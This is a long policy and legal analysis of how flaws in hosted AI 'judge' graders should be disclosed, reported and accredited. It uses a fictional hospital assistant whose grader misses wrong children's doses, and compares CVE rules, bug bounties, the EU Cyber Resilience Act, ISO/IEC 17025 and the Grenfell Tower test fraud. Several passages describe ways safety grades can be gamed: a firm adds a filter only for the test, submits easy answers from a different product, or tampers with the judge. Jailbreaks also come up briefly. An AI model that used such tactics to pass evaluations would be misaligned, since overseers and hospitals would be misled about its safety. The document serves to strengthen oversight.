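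Sometimes only one employee has noticed the problem. American courts usually treat a company as knowing what an employee knows if the information matters to that employee's job. An engineer who maintains the judge would meet this test, but a receptionist who opened the researcher's letter might not. Fraud is harder to establish. In the English case *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), an estate agent honestly praised a bungalow whose owner knew that it had serious defects. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the agent's statement with the owner's knowledge. A host could use the same argument if its sales staff praised a judge without knowing what its engineers had found, but this would not help it much against a negligence claim.

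### Coordinated disclosure

Software companies have a well-established process for handling security flaws, called *coordinated disclosure*. The person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, and both keep the details secret while the company works on a fix. Two voluntary international standards describe the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the company's dealings with outsiders, including how it receives reports and publishes warnings. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the company's internal work on the flaw.

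For the judge that misses children's doses, the process would go as follows:

1. **Report.** The researcher sends the host the judge's name and version, the date of the test, the affected topic and some examples.
2. **Confirmation.** The host acknowledges the report, tries to reproduce the problem and works out which versions and services it affects.
3. **Repair.** The host changes the judge's instructions, retrains the model or replaces it, then checks that the change has not caused new errors.
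4. **Notice.** The host tells its customers what was wrong and what they should do.
5. **Publication.** The host and the researcher agree on a date and publish an account of the problem.

The researcher can usually set a deadline for a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally publishes the details of a flaw after 90 days if the software's maker has not released a fix.

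The process works less well for graders than for ordinary software, partly because a grader may never be fully repaired. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code, but retraining a judge might only cut its miss rate on children's doses from 80% to 30%, and might also cause more false alarms. A host that waits for a full repair before disclosing a weakness may never disclose it, so a fixed deadline is more important for a grader than for most software.

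The host can also repair a grader without telling anyone. A company that sells installable software has to announce a repair because its customers must install it. AWS promises only "reasonable efforts" to notify customers of scheduled maintenance, with an exception for emergencies. That promise does not require AWS to explain what was wrong with the old version.

The biggest difference between repairing a grader and repairing a web server is that the grader's old grades stay in use. A repaired web server is safe from that flaw, but repairing a grader in September doesn't correct a grade it gave in March. A hospital that adopted an AI assistant because of the March grade still has the grade and the assistant, and has no reason to look at either again.

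It may also be unclear whom the researcher should tell. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where the security researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out that a flaw in a model offered through an online interface affects both the developer and every company that builds on the model. If the weak grader is Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic could retrain the model, but only Amazon knows which customers used it there for grading.

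### CVE identifiers

Security researchers give publicly known flaws standard names, called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. For example, CVE-2004-2761 refers to a weakness in MD5, an old method of detecting changes to a file. Several hundred organisations can assign the names, and many, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, do so for their own products.

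The system once had a gap for cloud services. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, explained that an earlier rule excluded flaws that customers could not control, and invited comments on changing it. The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) prohibit deciding whether to assign an identifier solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. The program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) also describe a label for flaws that affect only hosted services.

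A flaw in a hosted grader can therefore have a CVE identifier, but the judge's weakness on children's doses probably doesn't qualify. The rules cover flaws with a security impact, such as those that give an attacker more access. Under the same rules, the ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not normally count, and every judge model is an imperfect detector.

The bypass can still count if the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A researcher could argue that missing 80% of a class of answers makes the judge fundamentally ineffective for that class. The host would reply that the judge works well on most other answers. The rules slightly favour the researcher, because organisations that can't reach a clear decision should assign an identifier.

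The position changes if someone has tampered with the judge. The rules allow an identifier for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious. A flaw that let one customer alter another's grades would be an ordinary security flaw.

For flaws that qualify, the rules give a good reason why a host should not just repair its grader quietly. They recommend public disclosure if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or reassess their risk. The hospital would need to do so even after the host had repaired the grader. The rules also recommend assigning the flaw an identifier whether or not a repair exists.

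In most cases, the host gets the first chance to decide whether to assign a flaw an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the host declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the programme reviews it and can have another organisation assign the identifier. If the flaw is still secret and the host says it isn't a vulnerability, the researcher has to start a formal dispute.

### Bug bounties

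Many companies run *bug bounties*, programmes that pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. These programmes mostly cover attacks on a company's systems and data, and treat bad model behaviour separately.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. Google's bounty programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends reports of content that breaks its policies elsewhere. OpenAI has separate but partly overlapping channels for security vulnerabilities and harmful content. In November 2025 Amazon announced an invitation-only bounty for its Nova models, which covers jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) if they have security consequences. Microsoft's 2025 rules for its Copilot assistant excluded prompt attacks that affected only the attacker.

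A judge that overlooks a wrong dose would probably fall outside all of these programmes, since the flaw leaks no data and gives nobody access to anything. Under Longpre and colleagues' definitions, it is a *hazard* (a condition that might lead to an incident) and not yet an *incident* (a real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation). None of the four developer channels they compare lists hazards among the reports it accepts, although several independent databases do.

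Companies have a reasonable excuse for these limits. Anyone can get a chatbot to give a bad answer, and a company that paid for each one would receive thousands of reports about ordinary errors. But a grader is a measuring instrument, so a repeatable pattern of wrong verdicts is a fault in the product. A host could keep reports manageable by accepting only patterns, for example at least 30 examples of one type, labeled by a qualified person.

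### Protection for outside researchers

Companies usually promise not to sue people who follow the rules of their bounty programme, so a researcher who studies something outside the programme's scope may get neither that promise nor a reward.

Testing a safety judge often means feeding it harmful text, which can look like misuse. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven leading generative AI developers, none of which gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Some terms of service banned safety research outright, and companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws.

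The brief proposes a *safe harbor*, a promise to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. A useful one would rule out account suspensions as well as lawsuits, since a researcher can't test a hosted grader without an account. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor.

Security researchers have better protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. It's doubtful whether measuring a grader's errors on medicine doses counts as security research. At the workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said the law should explicitly cover testing for other problems, such as bias and harmful outputs.

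One argument against a broad safe harbor is that someone preparing to manipulate a grade could claim to be a researcher. A host can limit this risk by requiring researchers to register, promptly report what they find and never use it to obtain a grade for a product. These conditions would give a manipulator little protection and would be easy for honest researchers to meet.

### Two Amazon terms

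AWS's Service Terms contain two clauses that affect what a customer can say about a weak grader.

Clause 1.8 lets customers test AWS's services and publish the results. Anyone who does so must include "all information necessary to replicate" the test, and must give AWS the same information. AWS may also test the customer's products and publish the results, whatever the customer's terms say.

The clause is sensible because, without it, a competitor could publish a misleading comparison that nobody could check. Full details also make selective reporting harder.

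But the clause fits badly with coordinated disclosure. Suppose the researcher wants to warn hospitals that a judge on Bedrock missed 40 of 50 wrong doses. Replicating the test requires the 50 answers. If the researcher publishes them, anyone who wants to get a dangerous product past the judge can study them. If the researcher publishes only the result, AWS could say this breaks the agreement. The clause applies to "any disclosure", so a private warning to one hospital might raise the same problem.

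The researcher could argue that a report about a particular fault is not a benchmark or an evaluation of the service. If the judge is Claude, the researcher could also argue that the clause doesn't cover third-party content, although the grading template and the scoring software still belong to AWS. Neither argument is certain to succeed, and a cautious university lawyer might advise the researcher to say nothing. AWS could easily solve the problem by letting researchers give it the full details privately and publish a summary.

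Clause 2.5 concerns previews, which are services AWS has not fully released. A preview's existence and customers' observations about it are confidential. Under clause 2.3, AWS owns those observations, and customers may use them only to evaluate the preview internally.

A software firm that discovered a weakness in a preview grader could therefore tell AWS but not the hospital, unless the law required it to. Companies normally keep unfinished products confidential, and early testers are more candid when their comments stay private. The clause does more harm if a customer has already shown an outsider a grade from the preview. The simplest precaution is for hospitals to refuse grades from previews.

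### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report two kinds of event: an *actively exploited vulnerability*, meaning a flaw that an attacker is already using, and a severe incident that affects a product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

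| Deadline | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | General information and a first assessment |
| 14 days after a repair or other corrective measure is available | A final report on an exploited vulnerability |
| One month after the 72-hour notification | A final report on a severe incident |

The manufacturer sends each report once, through an online platform, to ENISA and the national response team. That team passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but can delay this in exceptional cases. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The Act's other main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

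These duties probably don't reach a stand-alone hosted judge. According to Orrick, the Act covers software supplied to users to run themselves, and usually doesn't cover software that runs remotely. Other EU laws already cover hosted services, according to DLA Piper's *cyber resilience act the fine line between saas and digital products* (2026), mainly the NIS2 directive on network security and, for the financial sector, the DORA regulation.

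The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to a remote service if it is part of a covered product. The product must be unable to perform one of its functions without the service, and the product's manufacturer must have designed the service's software or been responsible for its design. If a host sold a testing program that customers installed on their own computers, and that program sent answers to the host's judge, the judge would probably be covered. If the software firm offered its assistant as a phone app that used Amazon's standard guardrail, the guardrail would probably not be covered, because Amazon designed it independently.

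The assistant might escape the Act for another reason, because the Act excludes products that come under the EU's medical device regulation.

Even a covered grader would rarely trigger a report. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without its owner's permission. A judge that misses children's doses by accident doesn't meet that definition. An employee who secretly altered the judge might cause a severe incident, because the Act's definition of such an incident includes damage to the integrity of a product's functions.

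NIS2 could require a cloud host to report the same kind of tampering to the authorities if the incident was significant. The host might also have to tell its customers. The hospital is not the host's customer for this purpose, so neither law guarantees that it would hear about the tampering.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Researchers have proposed reporting systems that cover more than security. Workshop participants heard about one of these, *coordinated flaw disclosure*, which adapts the software disclosure process to AI. Its adjudication process is its most useful feature for graders, because a host and a researcher will often disagree about whether a set of wrong verdicts shows a weakness or just reflects the ordinary error rate.

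Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Existing forms range from seven fields for OpenAI's bounty programme to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Organisations that receive reports don't share them by default, so someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to contact each company.

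FLARE-AI has only six required fields and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases, so a researcher who finds a weakness in a hosted judge could notify Amazon and Anthropic together. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need a model's version and the route by which the user reached it, but most forms ask only for the model's name. For a judge, FLARE-AI's form should also ask for the grading template, the threshold and the date.

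These proposals better inform companies that can repair a grader, but they don't provide a way to reach people who already hold its grades.

### Telling people who hold old grades

There is a strong case for telling everyone who holds an affected grade. The hospital bears the risk but can't discover the weakness by itself, while the host knows about it and can easily warn the hospital. The hospital could then act immediately, for example by having a pharmacist read the assistant's answers about children's doses. As the next section explains, accredited laboratories already have a duty to correct faulty results.

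Hosts would object that a warning helps manipulators. If a host announces that its judge misses wrong doses for children, a dishonest seller learns where the judge is weak.

The objection that a warning would help people manipulate grades is weaker for judges than it seems. The tests behind old grades are over, so nobody can use the warning to change those grades. Future grades could be manipulated, but the host can prevent this by refusing to grade answers about children's doses until it has repaired the judge. The warning could also omit examples and give only the judge's version, the dates, the topic and the approximate size of the error.

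The objection is much stronger for guardrails, because they are protecting real users when the warning goes out. A host might reasonably tell customers privately first and give them time to add another filter. But it shouldn't wait indefinitely, since attackers may find the weakness themselves.

Hosts don't know who relied on a grade, but they know which accounts ran the affected judge, and those customers know where they sent the results. The host can notify these customers and require them to pass the notice on. The software firm would rather not tell the hospital that its grade is doubtful, so the hospital's contract should require the firm to forward any such notice within a few days.

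Too many warnings would be a problem as well, because people would stop reading them. A calculation can show whether a weakness could have changed a result. In the fictional case, the judge flagged 12 of 1,000 answers and the contract allowed fewer than 20. If only five of the unflagged answers concerned children's doses, the count would be 17 even if all five were harmful, and the assistant would still pass. However, a test with only five questions about children would be poor evidence that the assistant was safe for them. With 60 such answers, the count could be as high as 72. The firm could do this calculation in minutes.

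**Staged notice.** The host could notify affected customers within a week of confirming the weakness, and the public after a repair or 90 days, whichever came first. It could give the full technical details only to researchers who needed them. This is the best default for self-service judges because it gives customers time to retest before the weakness becomes public, and the deadline means the hospital can eventually find out even if the firm stays silent.

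A grade could expire after six months, or as soon as the product or the judge changed. The host wouldn't need to know who held it. The web industry is taking a similar approach with the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The issuer can cancel a faulty certificate, but browsers don't always check for cancellations, so the industry is cutting the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and 47 in 2029. An expiry date limits how long a false grade can do damage, but it doesn't help a hospital whose patients get wrong doses in the second month. Honest firms would also have to pay for repeat tests, although these would cost little at hosted prices.

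The host could number each grade and publish a register of the numbers of withdrawn grades. A hospital could look up its grade without the host knowing that the hospital existed, and the register wouldn't need to name any customers. The CVE system shows how to handle corrections and disagreements. Its organisations can update a published record, mark it as disputed, or reject it, but they must explain a rejection. The host could similarly mark a grade as "under review" while it checked a report.

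A register works only if people consult it, and a host that runs its own has a reason to keep the list short. A register would work best for badges, because the host could print a link to it on the badge. It would help less with an ordinary Bedrock grade, which a firm can copy into a sales document without the test job number. A hospital that wants to be able to check the grade should ask for that number and the judge's version before it signs.

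## Standards for testing services, and where they fall short

Laboratories that test food, toys and building materials have long had to deal with wrong results. Most follow ISO/IEC 17025, a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Hosts have no general duty to follow it when they grade chatbots, but it gives a good idea of what a careful testing service does.

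### How accreditation works

A laboratory that wants accreditation lists the tests it wants covered, and this list becomes its *scope*. An accreditation body then sends assessors to read the laboratory's procedures, interview its staff and look at its work. The *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Working Document* (2024), a checklist from the American accreditation body PJLA, has a row for each clause of the standard, where the assessor records the evidence and marks whether the laboratory conforms. Assessors must cover every clause at the first assessment and at each reaccreditation.

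A laboratory can also lose its accreditation. The US government's accreditation programme has procedures for suspension, revocation and appeals, set out in a handbook published by NIST, the US standards institute (NIST, 2020).

Accreditation covers only the tests listed in its scope. A laboratory accredited to test batteries can't present a chatbot's safety grade as an accredited result. The accreditor also doesn't approve each result, since its assessors see only some of the laboratory's work and have to trust the laboratory between visits.

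### A hosted judge compared with ISO/IEC 17025

The table compares seven parts of the standard with a grade that a customer buys on a host's ordinary terms, as the software firm did in the fictional case. The last column lists work that neither the host nor the customer has to do.

| Clause | What a laboratory must do | What the host does | What falls to the customer | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
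| 4.1 Impartiality | Identify risks to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces them | Offers judges from several suppliers (Amazon and Google) | Choose a judge with no ties to the product | Show the buyer how anyone dealt with the conflicts |
| 6.6 Bought-in services | Set requirements for suppliers, check them before use and monitor them | Chooses which models to offer | Pick a judge from the list | Check the judge against written requirements, then check it again later |
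| 7.2 Method validation | Show that the method suits its intended use, and revalidate it after changes that affect it | Microsoft has compared its evaluators with human labellers | Measure sensitivity and specificity on its own answers | Validate the judge for medical advice |
| 7.6 Uncertainty | Identify what makes the result uncertain and estimate the effect | Reports scores and rates | Work out the margin of error | Print that margin beside the grade |
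| 7.7 Checks on validity | Monitor results over time and compare them with other laboratories' | Runs whatever checks it chooses | Regrade a fixed set of answers | Compare the hosts' graders on the same blind samples |
| 7.8 Reports | Identify the item, method, dates and person who authorised the report | Supplies a full record of the verdicts | Decide what to pass on | Put a name to the result |
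| 7.10 Faulty work | Assess how serious the fault is and, where necessary, notify the client and recall the work | Can repair the judge without explaining what was wrong | Retest if it hears of a problem | Recall old grades |

The impartiality rules would not automatically disqualify a cloud company. ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017) lists ownership, finances, marketing and sales commissions among the relationships that can threaten impartiality, but adds that such a relationship doesn't necessarily create a risk. Amazon could in principle run an accredited laboratory if it could show assessors that its sales staff had no influence over the grades.

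The clause on validation would be harder to meet. The standard defines validation as showing that a method meets requirements "adequate for an intended use". Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human blood serum. Similarly, a host that had tested its judge on violent text would have to test it on medicine doses before grading the hospital assistant.

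The standard also requires a *decision rule*, which sets out how uncertainty affects a pass or fail. The contract in the fictional case had none. Even with an error-free judge, 12 harmful answers among 1,000 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.1% for the true rate. A cautious rule would require the whole interval to lie below the 2% limit, so the firm would have failed with 12 harmful answers and passed with 11. A real judge's errors would widen the interval, as the earlier correction showed.

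But the standard doesn't require a cautious rule. The laboratory and its customer agree on the rule, unless the specification already contains one. The firm could ask for a lenient rule, and the hospital would have no say unless its contract with the firm gave it one.

### Accreditation for a rented judge

If an independent laboratory wanted to sell accredited safety grades using a judge on Amazon Bedrock, its accreditor would first have to decide whether the judge is equipment or an outside testing service.

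A laboratory can't claim conformity with ISO/IEC 17025 for testing that it continually buys from someone else, so if Amazon is doing the testing, the laboratory can't include that testing in its scope. But the standard counts software as equipment, and a laboratory may use equipment outside its permanent control if it makes sure the equipment meets the standard's requirements.

The laboratory has a good case for treating the judge as equipment, much like a rented microscope, if it writes the prompts, collects the answers and interprets the verdicts itself. The case is weaker if the laboratory only uploads a customer's answers to Microsoft's fixed evaluators and passes on the defect rate, because Microsoft has then done most of the testing.

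According to PJLA, a laboratory must record the software version of its equipment, check the equipment before using it, and take practicable steps to prevent unintended adjustments. If the equipment isn't working properly, the laboratory must stop using it and investigate the effect on earlier results. The laboratory must also protect its information systems from tampering, and any outside operator of those systems must meet the same requirements.

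The hosts' standard terms would do little to help the laboratory meet these duties. It would have to negotiate a special contract that gave it notice of every change to the judge and access to records of who made each change. Alternatively, it could run an openly available model on its own computers, where nobody else could change the version. That model might be a worse judge than the best hosted ones, but the laboratory could measure its errors once for each type of product and know that the judge had not changed since.

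### Certifiers of products and management systems

ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers of products. A certifier can't certify a product that it designed or made, or that it advised the maker on, and the person who evaluates a product can't also make the final decision on certifying it. Any testing has to meet the relevant requirements of ISO/IEC 17025.

ISO/IEC 17065 also covers the period after certification. The maker must report changes that could affect the product's conformity, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate and must act against misleading use of it. These rules would be useful for the "Safety tested" badge discussed earlier, but they apply only if someone certifies the assistant, which a Bedrock summary does not do.

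ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for bodies that audit and certify *AI management systems*, the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. It adds rules on matters such as auditors' competence and the time an audit needs. The companies follow another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate can show that the software firm has a sensible process for handling complaints about wrong doses, but it doesn't show how often the assistant gives a wrong dose.

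Article 31 of the EU AI Act sets stricter independence rules for the notified bodies that certify high-risk systems. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, of other operators with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Neither the body nor its staff may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consulting work that threatens their independence. The body also needs liability insurance unless the state takes on its liability.

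A cloud company that sells high-risk AI systems, or helps build them, could hardly meet those conditions. It could still supply a judge to a notified body, and the Act doesn't specify whether this would make the company a subcontractor or only a supplier of tools. If the company is a subcontractor, Article 33 leaves the notified body fully responsible for the work and requires the provider's agreement. In either case, Article 31 requires the notified body to have enough in-house expertise to evaluate work done by outsiders. A body that couldn't tell whether the judge recognised a dangerous dose would not meet that requirement.

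The Act lets providers do their own assessments of most listed high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, but medical device law might still require a notified body to assess the hospital assistant.

### Whether accredited AI safety testing exists

Accredited laboratories test some AI products. For example, iBeta, an American company, is accredited through NIST's programme to test whether photographs and masks can fool face recognition software. This task is fairly well defined, because the tester presents a set of fakes and counts how many get through.

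It is unclear whether any laboratory is accredited to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. People disagree about what counts as harmful, and there is no shared reference set of medical test questions. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for a programme to accredit auditors of the most advanced AI companies, which suggests that no suitable one existed. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues describe standardised training and accreditation for AI auditors as "nascent" in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026).

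A firm that advertises "accredited AI assurance" may be accredited to audit a company's procedures rather than to test AI systems. In 2024 the audit firm Schellman announced that it was the first body to receive this kind of accreditation, for certifying AI management systems, from the American accreditor ANAB. A hospital can check what a firm's accreditation covers by looking up its scope in the accreditor's public directory.

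### Standards written for AI evaluation

In 2025 Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, for the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of organisations that test AI. According to Adan and colleagues' summary of its minimum conditions, the evaluator must be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore unexpected results and enough time to be thorough. It must decide the scope and methods of the test and how to present the findings, and be open about its methods.

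The grade in the fictional case would not count as an independent evaluation, because the software firm tested its own product. A laboratory hired by the hospital would be more independent. It could get plenty of computing power from a cloud company and question the assistant freely, but it would still depend on a judge that the host controls.

AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access, while Adan and colleagues also consider whether the evaluator can keep it. They judge independence partly by whether the evaluator can choose what to test without the infrastructure provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue testing when new models come out, and run hostile tests without risking its access. A laboratory using Bedrock might have trouble publishing because of AWS's rule on sharing replication details.

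Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can provide. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, and they examine the whole organisation instead of commenting mostly on a particular system.

Level 1 matches current best practice, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the most capable. Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and a broader view of the company's risks. It is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

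Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at Level 4, and someone worried about a manipulated grade would want that assurance most. But the hospital doesn't need to wait for it, because its problem is much smaller. Its clinicians can check a sample of one assistant's answers without knowing how the developer trained the model.

Hosts could use one idea from the proposal now. An audit finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true, much like the expiring grades discussed earlier.

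NIST has taken a less prescriptive approach. In January 2026 it published a draft of a voluntary guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. NIST has also worked on a broader standard for testing AI. According to its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation*, the draft standard would help people design suitable tests but would not prescribe detailed methods, because the methods are changing too fast. NIST planned to hand the draft to the international standards process, where NIST would have no more influence than a typical contributor.

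Caution is sensible, since a standard that required today's judges and templates might soon be out of date. But a standard can require a tester, whatever its method, to record which version of the judge it used, how many times it ran the test and who supplied the answers.

Governments are also trying to agree on common practices. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) provides guidance, but not accreditation, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. According to AISI, this was the network's first such guidance and was intended to support outside evaluators and make their results easier to compare.

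### Rules that require an outside assessment

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight for frontier models. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

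The companies later agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

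The accord would have little effect on the fictional case. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three hosts discussed here, did not. The audits also concern the companies' controls over frontier models, so they might not cover a judge that Google rents to a small software firm.

Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require this. The law doesn't cover a small firm that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model, either.

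### The critics and their interests

The main complaint about the accord is that it doesn't define an independent auditor. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of independence and no rules on conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise even if one had a far more rigorous audit. An auditor could agree to examine only a few risks, or could assess controls it had helped design. Customers might then take its favourable report as approval of the whole system.

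The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Strict rules on who may audit would probably bring the firm more business and could exclude university laboratories and small technical testers without accreditation. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues raises a similar concern because its contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and of UL Solutions, a large product-testing company.

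The criticism is still a good one, because nothing in the accord's four layers stops a developer from choosing a friendly auditor. The credit rating agencies showed the risk of letting the company under review pick and pay the reviewer. Desai also doesn't argue that accreditation alone is enough, and says neither technical testers nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

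A developer can reasonably reply that waiting for perfect rules before letting any outsider in would be foolish, but useful rules could be short. Requiring publication of the audit's scope, the auditor's financial ties and the excluded risks would cost very little and would not exclude any competent tester.

### Whether an auditor can rely on a hosted grade

An auditor under the accord could use a hosted judge to test whether a company's controls work. That company might own the judge, since Google sells judges and OpenAI owns the testing tool Promptfoo. The accord's published commitments don't prohibit this.

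International Standard on Auditing 620 has a useful rule for this situation. Financial auditors often need an outside expert, for example to value a mine or a pension fund. Auditors may use the expert's work, but they remain solely responsible for the audit opinion. They must also assess the expert's competence and objectivity and decide whether the work is good enough.

An AI auditor could treat a hosted grade in the same way. The auditor may use the grade as evidence, but an opinion based on the grade alone would be the host's opinion, and the host promises nothing about accuracy. Before relying on the grade, the auditor should collect the answers from the product on sale, keep to one version of the judge, measure its errors on similar answers and have qualified people read some of the answers it passed. The report should name the judge, much as an accredited laboratory must identify results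 from outside suppliers.

Kim and colleagues distinguish *audits*, which look mainly at what an AI system produces, from *assurance*, which also looks at how people build and run it. Even a sound grade would not show whether the software firm investigates complaints or retests after an update. Assurance reviewers can find this out by interviewing staff and reading records, but a well-run company can still sell an assistant that gives wrong doses, so the hospital needs both kinds of evidence.

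Some firms have started to combine examinations of a company's controls with technical tests. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that pairs SOC 2, an established examination of controls, with a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents and retesting every quarter. Quarterly tests are a clear improvement on a single test before the sale, but a host could still replace a judge, or a supplier could replace its product, the day after a test.

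### Grenfell Tower

Accreditation did not prevent the manipulation of safety tests for cladding and insulation used on Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London. On 14 June 2017, a fire there killed 72 people. It spread through these products, which manufacturers had sold with the help of test reports and certificates. In its final report in September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold them.

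Celotex made most of the tower's insulation. In early 2014, a test wall containing the product failed a large-scale fire test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a testing house. For a second test that May, Celotex added fire-resistant boards at critical points, and the wall passed. BRE's report did not mention the boards, and Celotex then marketed the insulation as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall. The inquiry found that BRE had been complicit in the second test.

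Even if the test equipment worked perfectly, the result could have been misleading, because the wall contained something buyers didn't know about. A software firm could do much the same by adding a filter to its assistant for the test and removing it before the sale.

A wall containing insulation made by Kingspan, another manufacturer, passed a test in 2005. Kingspan changed the product the following year but kept relying on the old report, which gave a genuine result for a product no longer on sale. The company did not withdraw the report until October 2020.

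The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certifier, issued certificates for Kingspan's insulation and Arconic's cladding panels. Arconic had test results showing that its panels burned much more fiercely when bent into the shape used on Grenfell Tower, and the inquiry found that it deliberately concealed this danger. Arconic denies misleading anyone. The inquiry also found that both companies' strategies succeeded largely because of the BBA's incompetence, and that the BBA had been too willing to accommodate its customers.

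The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited both BRE and the BBA. The inquiry concluded that UKAS's assessments lacked rigour and depended too much on the honesty and cooperation of the organisations it assessed.

Better standards would not have solved all of this. ISO/IEC 17025 already requires a report to clearly identify what the laboratory tested, so leaving the boards out of a report broke that rule. The notified body TÜV Rheinland similarly overlooked warning signs in the breast implant case. An accreditor for AI testers would need to do more than read their procedures. It could, for example, regrade a random sample of their past tests without warning.

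Hosted grades are much easier to check than fire test results were. A hospital that has the assistant's answers can have them regraded in an afternoon. Few buyers could check a manufacturer's fire test result, because repeating the test meant building and burning a wall several storeys high.

### Gaps in the standards

The largest gap in ISO/IEC 17025 is that it doesn't address deliberate manipulation by the customer. The standard requires laboratories to protect their own systems from tampering, but not to check whether a customer has supplied samples honestly. If the customer chooses what to submit, the laboratory need only state in its report that the results apply to the sample as received. A laboratory could therefore follow the standard while grading 1,000 easy answers from the wrong product.

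To close this gap, a tester could collect the answers itself from the product on sale and require a list of all earlier tests. The Grenfell inquiry similarly recommended that manufacturers of building products give the regulator each product's full testing history, and that certificates include the supporting test results.

The standard requires a laboratory to revalidate a method when a change affects the original validation, but the laboratory can do this only if it knows about the change. This duty doesn't bind the company that supplies the judge. If Amazon or Microsoft changed a judge without notice, the laboratory might discover the change only through its regular checks, after it had already issued some grades. A host could prevent this by giving every version a permanent number and printing it on each result.

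The rules on recalling faulty results are also weak. The laboratory decides when a recall is necessary, and it notifies its customer but not others who relied on the result. ISO/IEC rules also require it to keep what it learns during its work confidential unless the customer publishes it or agrees to its release, or the law or a contract requires disclosure. A laboratory that discovered that the assistant's grade was wrong might therefore have to tell the software firm and keep the error from the hospital.

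Regulators can require more. In its checklist for laboratories that tested health record software, NIST (2017) required any laboratory that recalled faulty work on a certified product to notify the accreditor, the federal health IT office, the certifiers and the vendor immediately and in writing. It didn't require the laboratory to contact hospitals. The rule also depended on a public list of certified products, where the authorities could record the problem, and no such list exists for hosted grades.

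ISO/IEC 17025 gives relying parties one right. Any interested person can complain to an accredited laboratory, which must investigate, and someone who did not do the original work must make or approve the decision. But the hospital would need a reason to suspect the grade before it could complain, and the standard provides no compensation if the complaint is justified. The hospital could protect itself better by requiring the firm, in their contract, to let the laboratory send the hospital the full report, consult it on the decision rule and notify it directly of any recall.
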